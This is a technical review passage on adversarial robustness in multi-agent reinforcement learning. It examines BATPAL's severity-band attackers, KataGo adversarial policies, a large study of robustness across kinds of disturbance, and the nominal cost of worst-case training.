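BATPAL's severity bands group attackers by the damage they do to an ordinary cooperative team, the *reference team*. In 2s3z, a StarCraft battle with five agents, Kazari and Dán put the reference team's return at 15.3 without an attack and 4 under the worst one. Dividing this range into four bands makes each about 2.8 points wide. An attacker in the mildest band leaves the reference team with at least 12.5 points, and one in the harshest band leaves it with at most 6.8.

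The reference team comes first, from ordinary MAPPO training. Each later round then goes as follows:

1. The program draws either no attack or a pair consisting of a victim and a band.
2. It runs that band's attacker with the current team and, in separate episodes, with the reference team.
3. It adjusts the attacker to do more harm to the current team without leaving its band.
4. It updates the belief network and the current team, much as EIR-MAPPO does.

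Let $V_{(1)}$ be the current team's return under the attacker $\hat\pi$, and $V_{(0)}$ the reference team's. If the band runs from $l$ to $h$, the attacker's objective is

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ V_{(1)}-\lambda\log\big(V_{(0)}-l\big)-\lambda\log\big(h-V_{(0)}\big).$$

The logarithmic terms grow without limit as $V_{(0)}$ approaches either edge, so they act as barriers, and $\lambda$ sets how far from the edge they begin to affect the attacker. If an attacker slips out of its band, the program temporarily ignores the current team and pushes the attacker back. Kazari and Dán prove that a version of this procedure converges, but it needs step sizes that take a lot of computation to find. The program they tested relies on PPO's limited updates instead, so the proof doesn't cover it.

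An attacker in the mildest band can still do great harm to the current team if it exploits a weakness that the reference team lacks.

### What the regret bound covers

Kazari and Dán bound the regret of a policy trained for band $k$ of $K$ by $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$. In 2s3z with four bands, the bound is 2.8 points for the mildest band and 11.3 for the harshest, which is the full range between no attack and the worst attack. With a single band, the bound would be 11.3 for every attacker, so dividing attackers into bands tightens it only for those outside the harshest band.

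The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state. It also applies to a policy tuned to one known victim and one known band, while a BATPAL team must infer both from partial observations.

### Ten attackers in StarCraft

Kazari and Dán used two StarCraft battles (2s3z and the ten-agent MMM), a five-agent foraging task, and Spread, the cooperative navigation task, with three agents. BATPAL had four bands. The other teams were ordinary MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO, a version of RAP adapted to teams, and Generalized Maxmin, an adaptation of Liu and colleagues' partial-control method in which the attacker acts on half the steps.

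Four of the ten attackers came from BATPAL's own training, one per band, and three came from the training of the robust baselines. No team had trained with the remaining three. Kazari and Dán made these by freezing a team and training an attacker against it. ACT is trained only to minimise the team's return. DYN-1 and DYN-2 are also trained to look normal, DYN-2 more strongly.

For comparison, a separate team was trained against each attacker and told which one it was facing. This *informed team* shows roughly how much of the damage is avoidable. BATPAL beats it in a few cases, so its performance isn't a strict upper bound.

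The table gives win rates in 2s3z, in per cent. Each attacker controlled each of the five agents for 50 games.

| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen. Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Informed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL, band 1 (mildest) | 66 | 49 | 84 | 79 | 58 | 96 |
| BATPAL, band 2 | 55 | 12 | 18 | 39 | 11 | 94 |
| BATPAL, band 3 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 73 |
| BATPAL, band 4 (harshest) | 70 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 73 |
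| From EIR-MAPPO | 38 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 65 |
| From Gen. Maxmin | 50 | 15 | 64 | 47 | 8 | 69 |
| From RAP | 51 | 19 | 1 | 58 | 0 | 64 |
| ACT | 72 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| DYN-1 | 52 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 83 |
| DYN-2 | 71 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 38 | 90 |

With 250 games per cell, chance alone gives a standard error of up to about three points, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

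Generalized Maxmin and RAP both do well against the attackers they trained with, but much worse against some others. Generalized Maxmin wins 64 per cent of games against its own attacker, close to the informed team's 69 per cent, but only 1 per cent against RAP's. RAP wins 58 per cent against its own attacker and 17 per cent against EIR-MAPPO's. For comparison, ordinary MAPPO wins 8 per cent against Generalized Maxmin's attacker and 0 per cent against RAP's. Some robustness does carry over, since RAP wins 47 per cent against Generalized Maxmin's attacker, which it had never met.

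Generalized Maxmin may have collapsed simply because the test attacker exceeded the budget assumed in training. The training attacker controlled the victim only half the time, so permanent control is a perturbation the training did not model. *ROMANCE*, whose training attackers may strike only a limited number of times, also does badly, with 23 per cent against the mildest band and 5 per cent against the harshest. Kazari and Dán say that this comparison is unfair to *ROMANCE*.

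EIR-MAPPO's result is harder to excuse, because its uncertainty set already contains anything that one agent can do for a whole episode, including every attacker in the table. If its training had reached an equilibrium, its own attacker would have been the most harmful one possible. But the attackers from BATPAL's three harsher bands cut its win rate from 20 per cent to 12, 9 and 7, although they were trained against a different team. (Attackers minimise return, which isn't quite the same as minimising win rate.) So training had not found the worst case within the set. Kazari and Dán draw a similar conclusion and attribute this to attackers that got stuck in local optima.

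EIR-MAPPO performed much better against unfamiliar attacks in earlier tests by Li, Guo and colleagues, who used a smaller battle. Kazari and Dán ran the original code on a larger, harder battle, so the difference in results may reflect the battle as much as the harder attackers.

Oddly, BATPAL's win rate is highest against the harshest band, at 70 per cent, and the informed team's advantage is largest in the two mildest bands. A mild attacker behaves more like a normal teammate, so BATPAL may be slower to recognise it. But this pattern doesn't appear in the foraging task.

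### The other tasks

The robust baselines do much better on MMM, probably because losing one agent in ten matters less than losing one in five. EIR-MAPPO wins 83 per cent of games against its own attacker and 82 per cent against RAP's. RAP wins 84 per cent against its own and 80 per cent against EIR-MAPPO's. Ordinary MAPPO never falls below 37 per cent. Generalized Maxmin still drops from 92 per cent against its own attacker to 49 per cent against RAP's.

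The first number in each cell of the next table is the average score against ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, and the second is the lowest score against any of the ten attackers. Both are calculated from Kazari and Dán's results.

| Task | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen. Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Informed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 65 / 38 | 39 / 7 | 30 / 0 | 38 / 8 | 16 / 0 | 83 / 64 |
| MMM | 88 / 78 | 72 / 61 | 78 / 49 | 80 / 74 | 45 / 37 | 91 / 84 |
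| Foraging | 49 / 26 | 24 / 0 | 39 / 3 | 23 / 15 | 28 / 0 | 58 / 35 |
| Spread | 73 / 61 | 49 / 47 | 60 / 47 | 13 / 0 | 58 / 53 | 78 / 66 |

The StarCraft figures are win rates. The other two rows are rewards, rescaled to run from the lowest result in the comparison to about the highest. A zero in foraging therefore means a reward of 0.40, compared with a best of 0.74, rather than total failure.

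In Spread, ordinary MAPPO has a better worst score than any of the three robust baselines. It also beats EIR-MAPPO and RAP against the unfamiliar attackers in both Spread and foraging. RAP's policy in Spread was already poor without an attacker, so its result there is better evidence of failed training than of poor robustness. EIR-MAPPO's policy in Spread was not poor without an attacker, and its robust training seems to have left the team more vulnerable to unfamiliar attackers than ordinary training did.

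BATPAL has the highest average in every row. In the individual tests against unfamiliar attackers, it leads the other four teams in 11 of 12 and trails RAP by three points in the other. These results are the best evidence for the method because no team had an advantage from its own training.

In Kazari and Dán's results, BATPAL beats the robust baselines in seven of 12 cases against the attackers those baselines trained with, though the paper says it almost always does. Two of its five losses are by three points, but in foraging Generalized Maxmin beats it by 68 to 38.

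The results differ between two further StarCraft battles. In 1c3s5z, BATPAL never falls below 87 per cent against seven attackers, while each of the robust baselines drops to 64 or lower. In 11m, a battle with 11 marines, EIR-MAPPO's attacker holds BATPAL to 29 per cent. EIR-MAPPO and RAP are better in the worst case there, with lows of 39 and 40 per cent.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kazari and Dán retrained BATPAL with one part changed at a time. These are the win rates in 2s3z, in per cent:

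| Variant | ACT | DYN-1 | From Gen. Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| No belief | 33 | 30 | 36 |
| True victim and band supplied | 34 | 42 | 39 |
| Attackers updated without PPO's limits | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Four fixed attackers | 42 | 14 | 19 |

The last row is a test of whether training against varied attackers is enough. The four fixed attackers made different trade-offs between doing damage and looking normal, and they came from the same procedure as DYN-1. Yet the team that trained with them wins only 14 per cent of its games against DYN-1. Kazari and Dán conclude that a diverse set of attackers is necessary but not sufficient. A fixed attacker does not adapt to the team's countermeasures, so the team can learn a response that works only against that attacker's exact moves.

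The comparison with fixed attackers changes two things at once, because those attackers do not belong to severity bands and do not keep learning. The variant without PPO's limits on update size comes closer to isolating the effect of the bands. Its attackers keep learning, but large updates move them out of their bands, and the win rate against ACT falls from 72 to 41 per cent. Some of that drop could still come from weaker attackers.

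Giving the team the true severity band instead of a belief about it makes the team perform worse in 2s3z. This is surprising, since EIR-MAPPO matched a version that knew the true types in Li, Guo and colleagues' tests. Kazari and Dán explain that a band indicates how severe an attack is but not how the attacker behaves. A team that knows the exact band can tailor its play to the one attacker it has always met under that label, while a team with an uncertain belief has to keep a more general response ready, which is perhaps more useful against an unfamiliar attacker.

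In Spread the differences are smaller, and there the true label even helps against DYN-1 (78 against 67 on the rescaled score).

The number of bands matters a lot in 2s3z. With three bands instead of four, the win rate falls from 72 to 16 per cent against ACT and from 52 to 23 per cent against DYN-1. EIR-MAPPO, which Kazari and Dán describe as BATPAL with a single type of attacker, wins 35 and 27 per cent. Three bands therefore did worse than one, and the jump at four is too abrupt for the theory to explain. The jump could be due to luck in training, since Kazari and Dán don't report the spread between runs for these figures. Elsewhere, choosing three, four or five bands makes less difference.

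BATPAL took between 2.4 and 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary MAPPO, a little longer than the other robust methods.

### More than one hijacked agent

All these tests were run in simulation with one hijacked agent at a time. To cover several at once, Kazari and Dán treat the hijacked agents as one compound agent with a joint action. The idea is simple but requires a lot of training, because a team of ten has 120 possible groups of three and training has to cover them all.

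One test in MMM used a team trained for three victims. When ACT controlled two agents, BATPAL won 32 per cent of games, compared with 24 per cent for RAP and 6 per cent for Generalized Maxmin. When ACT controlled three, every team lost every game. The test included no informed team, so it's unclear whether any policy could have done better.

Kazari and Dán also evaluated their own method, partly with attackers from its own training. More seriously, they did not train a new attacker against each finished team, as Littman did with his challengers. Every team faces the same three attackers, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, and Kazari and Dán don't say which frozen team these learned to attack. BATPAL's worst result of 38 per cent in 2s3z is therefore an optimistic estimate of its true worst case. Research on Go shows that the difference between measured and true worst cases can be large.

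### Go programs and freshly trained adversaries

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, far better than any human. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries that exploit KataGo's weaknesses without playing strong Go. The best-known adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This *cyclic attack* won 97 per cent of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits, though the adversary loses to amateurs.

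In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences. They tested each defended program against the known attack, then against a new adversary trained to beat that program.

KataGo's developer had already added the first defence, which starts a small share of training games from hand-written cyclic positions. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that adversary against it, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence had taken, and the adversary won 92 per cent of games. More search helped KataGo, but a later adversary still won 56 per cent of games against a newer version at 65,536 visits.

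The second defence alternated between training the adversary and training the program for nine rounds, much like RARL and most of the team methods in the previous section. With enough search, the final program reliably beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. The last adversary, trained against the final program, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary started from an old checkpoint and was not trained in the intermediate rounds. Its training used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the program's, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

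The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

Most of the successful new adversaries used another version of the cyclic attack. In a comment on *Beyond the board*, an online post about this work, KataGo's developer also classifies the attack on the transformer and the one from the old checkpoint as cyclic. The defended programs had encountered thousands of rings but still misjudged the next variation, which a human player would handle easily. One non-cyclic adversary tricked KataGo into giving away two stones and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

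Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers lowers the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. They measured this on 24 games from the original attack and did not train a new adversary. The network may be less robust to an adversary trained against it, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked safe until somebody trained one against it.

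### From Go to teams

Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for robustness because the program is superhuman, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and playing well already means preparing for an opponent. They infer that robustness will be even harder to achieve in less favourable settings.

For teams, this inference is weaker than it seems. Amateurs can avoid losing to a cyclic attack, so every such defeat is avoidable, but a team that loses a vital member may have no good reply. Even the informed team loses about a third of its 2s3z games against the harsher attackers. However, a team has other members who can cover for the one that fails, whereas KataGo plays alone.

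Lauffer, Shah and colleagues argue in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) that adversarial training has succeeded mostly in zero-sum games, because in cooperative tasks it rewards *self-sabotage*. If two drones have to lift a load together, the most harmful partner is one that never lifts. The other drone then earns nothing whatever it does, and so learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues cite two other groups that met the same problem when extending adversarial training to cooperation. BATPAL's milder bands exclude self-sabotaging partners, because the reference team must still earn most of its usual return.

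In a small experiment, *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) tests frozen teams against freshly trained attackers. Six agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps, and each agent either claims it or yields. If one agent claims, it gets the whole unit. If several claim, they waste part of it and split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent with the least. The attacker is a defector that wants as much as possible for itself, so it is more greedy than hostile.

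Savcı measured the defector's take as a multiple of its fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means it took everything. The defector took everything from a team trained to share the resource fairly with no defectors in training. Teams trained against a scripted defector, which always claims, held a new defector to 1.9 to 2.2 times its fair share, depending on how much a contested claim wastes. Teams trained against a growing collection of learned defectors held it to 1.2 to 1.5 times. As in BATPAL's ablation, training against attackers that learn worked better than training against one with a fixed routine.

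The new defector mostly refrained from claiming for the first three quarters of the episode, then began to claim when the team had little time left to retaliate. When contested claims wasted most of the resource, the crude script that always claims took more from the team than the trained defector. A newly trained attacker can therefore miss the worst case too, and Savcı's audits use whichever of the two does more damage.

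## Correlational evidence: robustness across kinds of disturbance, and why it may not carry over

Every attacker in Kazari and Dán's tests took over an agent's actions. Real teams also face faulty sensors and weather that differs from the simulation. Li, Mao and colleagues tested trained teams under disturbances to observations, actions and the environment, and checked whether teams that did well under one kind also did well under the others.

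### 82,620 tests

Li, Mao and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents that differ from one another. They changed one of 15 training settings (*hyperparameters*) at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version five times on each of 18 tasks, then froze the teams and tested each in 27 ways. One test had no disturbance, and 13 had a disturbance throughout. The other 13 measured recovery by starting the team in the state a disturbance had left it in.

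These numbers multiply to the 82,620 experiments in the study's headline, so that figure counts tests. Dividing by 27 gives 3,060 trained teams, though the real number may be higher because the product has no factor for the three algorithms. The work took about 230,000 GPU hours, or 26 years on a single graphics card.

Six tasks use a pair of simulated robot hands. Another six use quadrotors, which must hold a formation, steer around obstacles, swap places or fly through an oncoming group. The rest come from traffic control and from voltage control in power grids, where a team has up to 38 agents.

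Observation and action disturbances each come in three types:

| Target | Random | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | The false reading that changes the action probabilities most | A network trained to pick harmful readings |
| Actions | Random actions | The action with the lowest estimated value or probability | A policy trained to lower the team's return |

Each of these six affects either all agents, with a budget of 0.1, or a single agent, with a budget of 0.2. The thirteenth disturbance changes the environment. The program runs 50 episodes with randomly drawn values for quantities such as mass and velocity and records the worst result.

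The budgets make it hard to separate the number of affected agents from the strength of the attack. With two quadrotors, the single-agent and whole-team budgets both total 0.2, but with 38 agents the whole-team budget totals 3.8, which is 19 times the single-agent total. Also, in the study's appendix the learned action attacker controls its single victim permanently, while in the main text it does so for a fifth of the steps.

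Besides physical properties, the environment disturbance changes the reward for a collision and, in the power grids, the upper and lower limits of acceptable voltage. If the program draws those two limits independently, the upper limit falls below the lower one in about 41 per cent of draws, and no team can then satisfy both.

### Which kinds of robustness go together

Li, Mao and colleagues put the returns from different tasks on a common scale, then calculated the correlation between the teams' returns under each pair of disturbances. Correlations were lower between observation, action and environment disturbances than between different types of observation disturbance or different types of action disturbance. The correlations also depended on whether a disturbance affected one agent or all of them. The researchers tested both differences with an analysis of variance, which compares group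 averages. The last column of the table is a recalculation explained below.

| Comparison | Outcome | Reported result | Approximate $F$ with each pair counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, action, environment | Robustness | $F(2,153)=9.53$, $p<0.001$ | 4.7 ($p\approx0.01$) |
| Observation, action, environment | Recovery | $F(2,153)=14.51$, $p<0.001$ | 7.1 ($p\approx0.001$) |
| One agent or all agents | Robustness | $F(1,142)=4.36$, $p<0.05$ | 2 (not significant) |
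| One agent or all agents | Recovery | $F(1,142)=7.00$, $p<0.05$ | 3.3 (not significant) |

Going by the numbers in brackets, the first analysis used 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs. It most likely counted every pair twice, once in each direction, which roughly doubles $F$ without adding information. The second analysis used 144 values, also more than the number of pairs. If so, the difference between kinds of disturbance is still significant after correcting for the double counting, but the difference between one agent and all agents is not. Even the corrected figures somewhat overstate the significance, because each disturbance appears in 12 pairs, so the correlations are not independent.

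Li, Mao and colleagues describe the kinds of disturbance as uncorrelated, but their analysis supports only the weaker claim that some correlations are lower than others. If the average correlation were 0.9 within a kind and 0.6 between kinds, the difference could be highly statistically significant, but robustness to bad actions would still usefully predict robustness to bad observations.

### Strong attacks and ordinary skill

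Teams that performed better without a disturbance also tended to perform better under a mild one, but this link weakened as attacks did more damage. Li, Mao and colleagues report that attack severity correlated with this weakening at 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for recovery (both $p<0.001$). A designer who expects only small disturbances could therefore get much of the available robustness from ordinary training.

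Part of this trend may be automatic, because a severe enough attack brings every team close to the lowest possible score. When all the scores are nearly equal, skill can't predict much of the remaining variation.

The trend also varies by kind of disturbance. For environment disturbances, the correlation is 0.99 but not statistically significant, which is possible only if it was calculated from three points, presumably one per algorithm. For action disturbances, the correlation for robustness is 0.37 ($p=0.19$), and it rises to 0.69 ($p<0.05$) when Li, Mao and colleagues exclude MADDPG. They had a reason to treat MADDPG separately, since it withstood action disturbances better than the other two algorithms, but they decided to exclude it after seeing the results.

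MAPPO and HAPPO did better than MADDPG under observation disturbances. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute MADDPG's strength to the noise it adds to actions throughout training, which is plausible. They attribute the strength of MAPPO and HAPPO to a centralised critic, but this can't explain why the two did better than MADDPG, which also has one.

### The effect of training settings

Hyperparameters affected performance more than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks ($p<0.001$). Teams did better when the critic learned faster than the actor ($t(161)=10.02$) and when the networks used Leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative inputs ($t(161)=6.31$). More exploration helped MAPPO and HAPPO ($t(107)=6.64$). Three standard techniques made teams do worse: GAE, which smooths the estimates of how good each action was ($t(107)=7.44$); PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets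 ($t(107)=4.84$); and sharing one network among all agents ($t(161)=7.01$).

All these results have $p<0.001$, but the tests seem to pool three scores (undisturbed return, robustness and recovery) for each algorithm and task, which would give the 162 pairs that $t(161)$ implies. Three scores from the same teams aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the $p$-values suggest. The test of network sharing also appears to include HAPPO, which doesn't support sharing.

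Some of the advice changes when settings are combined. In a regression on the combined gains, Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE have negative weights, so the more either change helped on its own, the smaller the combined gain tended to be. Network sharing has a positive weight, and Li, Mao and colleagues recommend it for teams of similar agents.

With the best settings for each task, undisturbed return rose by 52.60 per cent on average, robustness by 34.78 per cent and recovery by 60.34 per cent. These figures are probably optimistic, because Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings by their scores in the same tests. For a fairer check, they retrained ERNIE, the method that trains smooth policies, with the settings that had worked for ordinary teams. Its undisturbed return rose by 89.43 per cent, robustness by 65.83 per cent and recovery by 82.96 per cent compared with the default settings.

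Gains of this size make many of the comparisons in earlier sections harder to interpret. Whether a robust method beats its baseline can depend partly on how well the common settings happen to suit it. The ERNIE result doesn't show how much ERNIE itself adds, since both sides of the comparison used it.

### What the correlations cannot settle

Apart from ERNIE, the teams trained without an adversary. Their robustness varied because their algorithms, hyperparameters and random starting weights varied. The correlations therefore don't show how training a team against bad actions affects its robustness to false observations.

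Correlation also depends on how the teams rank against each other, not on how well they perform. Suppose three teams score 90, 91 and 92 under action noise and 92, 90 and 91 under observation noise. The correlation is −0.5, although every team copes well with both. Scores under two disturbances could also have a correlation of 1 while every team does badly under both.

Li, Mao and colleagues also define robustness as the *average* return over the disturbances, as in domain randomisation. A team that scores 9 under 12 disturbances and 0 under the thirteenth averages 8.3, which ranks it above a team that scores 8 under all of them. A worst-case objective would reverse the ranking. The greedy and learned attacks search for harmful perturbations, but the overall score averages their results with those of random noise.

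The study therefore gives good reason to test each kind of disturbance separately, as Li, Mao and colleagues advise. It is weaker evidence that worst-case training fails to carry over from one kind to another. Experiments that train against one disturbance and test on another provide better evidence, and they point to several causes.

### Outside the uncertainty set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the chosen set, and the bound calculated earlier shows how much return a team can lose just outside it. A set can also leave out disturbances of the same general kind as those it includes. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains a robot to cope with actuators that multiply its commands by fixed factors for a whole episode, as a worn motor might. Its stated limitations include delayed commands and actuators that hit their maximum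 output. Both are action faults, but they change the timing or limits of the robot's movements, so the method would need a new formulation to handle them.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports a similar gap for a single-agent method. The method's performance held steady under an attack based on learned action values, at every strength tested, but fell by 42.1 per cent after a change to the robot's body shape that the experimenters classed as easy.

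Training against small perturbations can make a policy worse at handling other kinds. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained policies on Atari games, including one trained with the smoothness penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Increasing the image's brightness by 3.1 to 20 units made an adversarially trained policy's performance collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them leaves a policy vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness.

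Korkmaz's other results are less clear. One comparison tested six image changes at fixed strengths in two games. In 32 of the 36 results, the policy lost at least 95 per cent of its score, so most of the tests were too hard to separate the methods. The largest difference favours adversarial training. On blurred images of one game, the policy with the smoothness penalty lost 0.3 per cent of its score, while the ordinary policy lost 98.3 per cent. This result is compatible with the explanation, because blurring removes fine detail, but it contradicts the general claim that ordinary training is more robust.

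### When one disturbance can imitate another

Robustness sometimes carries over to other kinds of disturbance. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024), when the tests changed mass or friction, simulated robots trained against perturbed actions did better in most environments than robots trained without them. This agrees with Pinto and colleagues' hypothesis that an adversary that can push the robot can imitate a change in friction, so the robot has in effect already trained on it.

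The same reasoning suggests that robustness to action disturbances may carry over to observation disturbances, but not the reverse. An attacker with full control of an agent can imitate the effect of any false observation, but false observations can produce only actions that the agent's own policy would choose in response to some observation.

Li, Guo and colleagues found that EIR-MAPPO's robustness carried over to false observations, but that RMAAC, the actor-critic method He and colleagues designed for false observations, failed under hijacked actions. Li, Mao and colleagues cite the EIR-MAPPO paper for the opposite result, that policies trained against hijacked actions remain vulnerable to bad observations, even though Simin Li is the first author of both papers.

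The size of the attacker's budget may explain why action robustness would carry over in one study and not in the other. Suppose a drone always brakes near a wall, and a false reading makes it accelerate. An attacker with full control can make it accelerate every time, but one with a budget of 0.2 can do so in only a fifth of steps. A team could therefore withstand the weaker attacker and still crash when the sensor fails. EIR-MAPPO trained against full control, while most of the action disturbances in Li, Mao and colleagues' study are partial.

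### A search that stops too early

A team can also fail against a perturbation *inside* its uncertainty set if training never found that perturbation. A gradient search can get stuck in a local optimum, as in the one-dimensional example for M3DDPG. Kazari and Dán give the same reason for why, in the attack matrix, attackers from BATPAL's training hurt EIR-MAPPO more than its own attacker did.

Widening the set wouldn't help here and might make the search harder. Kazari and Dán search separately within each severity band to improve the chance of finding harmful attackers. As they acknowledge, this only reduces the problem, since a search can also get stuck inside a band.

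### Learning one attacker's habits

A team can also overfit to the one attacker it trains against. According to Kazari and Dán, its return against a different attacker may then fall below the minimum that a true worst-case policy would guarantee. Vinitsky and colleagues found direct evidence of this for single robots when they swapped adversaries, and BATPAL's weak results after training with four fixed attackers are evidence of it for teams.

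Overfitting can occur without an attacker. In one of Li, Mao and colleagues' quadrotor tasks, two drones that shared a goal among obstacles still reached it, with minor collisions, when the test added more and larger obstacles. But the drones had learned to approach the goal from a distance. When a recovery test gave them an easier start, close to the goal and with no disturbance, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and the pair then struggled to hold position. Li, Mao and colleagues attribute this to observation histories that closely resemble those from training but need a slightly different response.

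### Disturbances that call for opposite behaviour

A perfect search over a varied set of attackers may still produce a team that fails elsewhere, because the best response to one disturbance can be a bad response to another. Suppose a drone tries to hover at position 0. At each step it reads its position $x_t$ with an error $n_t$, corrects a fraction $k$ of the displacement it sees, and then suffers an error $w_t$ in its movement:

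$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k(x_t+n_t)+w_t.$$

If the errors are random, independent and centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_n^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$, the variance of its position in the long run is

$$\frac{k^2\sigma_n^2+\sigma_w^2}{k(2-k)}.$$

A high $k$ removes movement errors quickly, but it also makes the drone chase every false reading:

| Fraction corrected, $k$ | Movement errors only (variance 1) | Sensor errors only (variance 1) | Both |
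|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 0.11 | 2.89 |

A drone trained only on movement errors would learn $k=1$, which is the worst of the three values when only the sensor is noisy. But this conflict depends on the form of the disturbance. If the sensor instead has a constant bias of 1, the drone ends up 1 away from its target whatever $k$ is. Correcting less then doesn't help, and $k=1$ is a good response to both faults.

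Kazari and Dán argue for severity bands based on a similar conflict, since it is still worth cooperating with a teammate that has a slightly faulty motor but not with one that has been fully hijacked.

An invented payoff table shows how such conflicts affect training. A team has four policies to choose from, with these returns:

| Policy | No disturbance | Action noise | Observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
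| P1 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| P2 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| P3 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| P4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary training picks P1. Worst-case training against action noise alone picks P2, which guarantees 7 as long as observations are correct. Under observation noise, P2 earns 2, less than P1's 4. Training against observation noise alone picks P3, which earns 2 under action noise, less than P1's 3. In both cases the search found the exact optimum for its set of disturbances, and there was no attacker to overfit to. Only training against both kinds of noise picks P4, which guarantees 5.

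Across these four policies, the correlation between the last two columns is −0.83. This doesn't prove that the two disturbances conflict, because a better policy may exist. Suppose a fifth policy earned 9 without a disturbance and 6 under either kind of noise. Training against both would find it and guarantee 6. Training against action noise alone would still pick P2, which earns 7 under that noise. A team can therefore fail under the second disturbance simply because its training didn't reward preparing for it.

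This limits what existing experiments can show about real conflicts. The contrast between MADDPG and the two PPO-based algorithms fits the idea that action noise and observation noise favour different behaviour. However, the algorithms differ in many other ways, and nobody has shown that a single policy couldn't match the best of them under both kinds of noise.

### How far a wider set can help

The obvious remedy is to put every expected disturbance into the uncertainty set. This works in the table, where it selects P4, but the guarantee falls to 5 from P2's guarantee of 7 against action noise alone. Enlarging the set can never raise the guarantee. Training with random variation over the same three conditions, weighted equally, would not select P4, because P4 averages 5.33 and P1, P2 and P3 each average 5.67.

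P4's guarantee also covers only one disturbance at a time. A worn motor and a bad sensor may occur together, but the table has no return for that combination. The set of disturbances grows quickly if it includes combinations. The disturbances in *Robust Gymnasium* can act at every step, once per episode or at varying intervals, and can also falsify the reward the agent observes. In a team, they can also vary in which agents they affect.

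A wider set can also make the adversary too strong for the team to learn anything, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the effects of perturbations build up over an episode. The paper notes that changes to the dynamics can be kept plausible by letting the adversary vary only a few physical parameters rather than choose freely at every step. Such a set is easier to learn from but covers fewer disturbances.

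A team could also try to recognise the disturbance and adapt, as EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL do with hijacked teammates. If it used P2 under action noise and P3 under observation noise, it would earn 7 in both cases, more than any fixed policy in the table guarantees. But it would have to identify the fault from observations that may be false. If it mistook one kind of noise for the other, it would earn only 2.

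## What worst-case training costs when nothing goes wrong

A team that has prepared for action noise may fly most of its missions without any. The cost of preparing is the nominal return that its policy $\pi$ gives up compared with the best policy for the undisturbed environment:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';u_0)-J(\pi;u_0).$$

In the payoff table of the last section, P1 earns 10 without a disturbance and P2 earns 8, so choosing P2 loses 2 points. Under action noise, P1 earns only 3 and P2 earns 7. If action noise occurs in a share $p$ of missions, P1 averages $10-7p$ and P2 averages $8-p$, so P2 is better on average only if noise occurs in more than a third of missions. In general, a policy that earns $c$ less than the alternative on a calm mission and $g$ more on a disturbed one is better on average once $p$ exceeds $c/(c+g)$.

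P4 guarantees 5 points under either kind of noise but gives up 4 points when there is no noise. If the two kinds are equally common, P4 has the best average of the four policies only when noise occurs in more than four missions out of five. With noise in one mission out of ten, P4 averages 5.9 and P1 averages 9.35. An operator who can't tolerate a single very bad mission might still choose P4 despite its much lower average.

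Measured costs can be negative, although the cost as defined here cannot. Nobody knows the best nominal policy for a large task, so experimenters compare the robust team with an ordinarily trained team, which may have learned poorly.

### A robust team can be a short-sighted one

For the contamination set, in which nature takes over a transition with probability $\rho$, theory shows exactly what the team gives up. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this model for systems that face random perturbations, attacks or outliers in the data. Nature does most harm by sending the team to the worst state of all, so for a team with one shared reward the robust Bellman equation is

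$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]+\gamma\rho\min_{s'}V(s').$$

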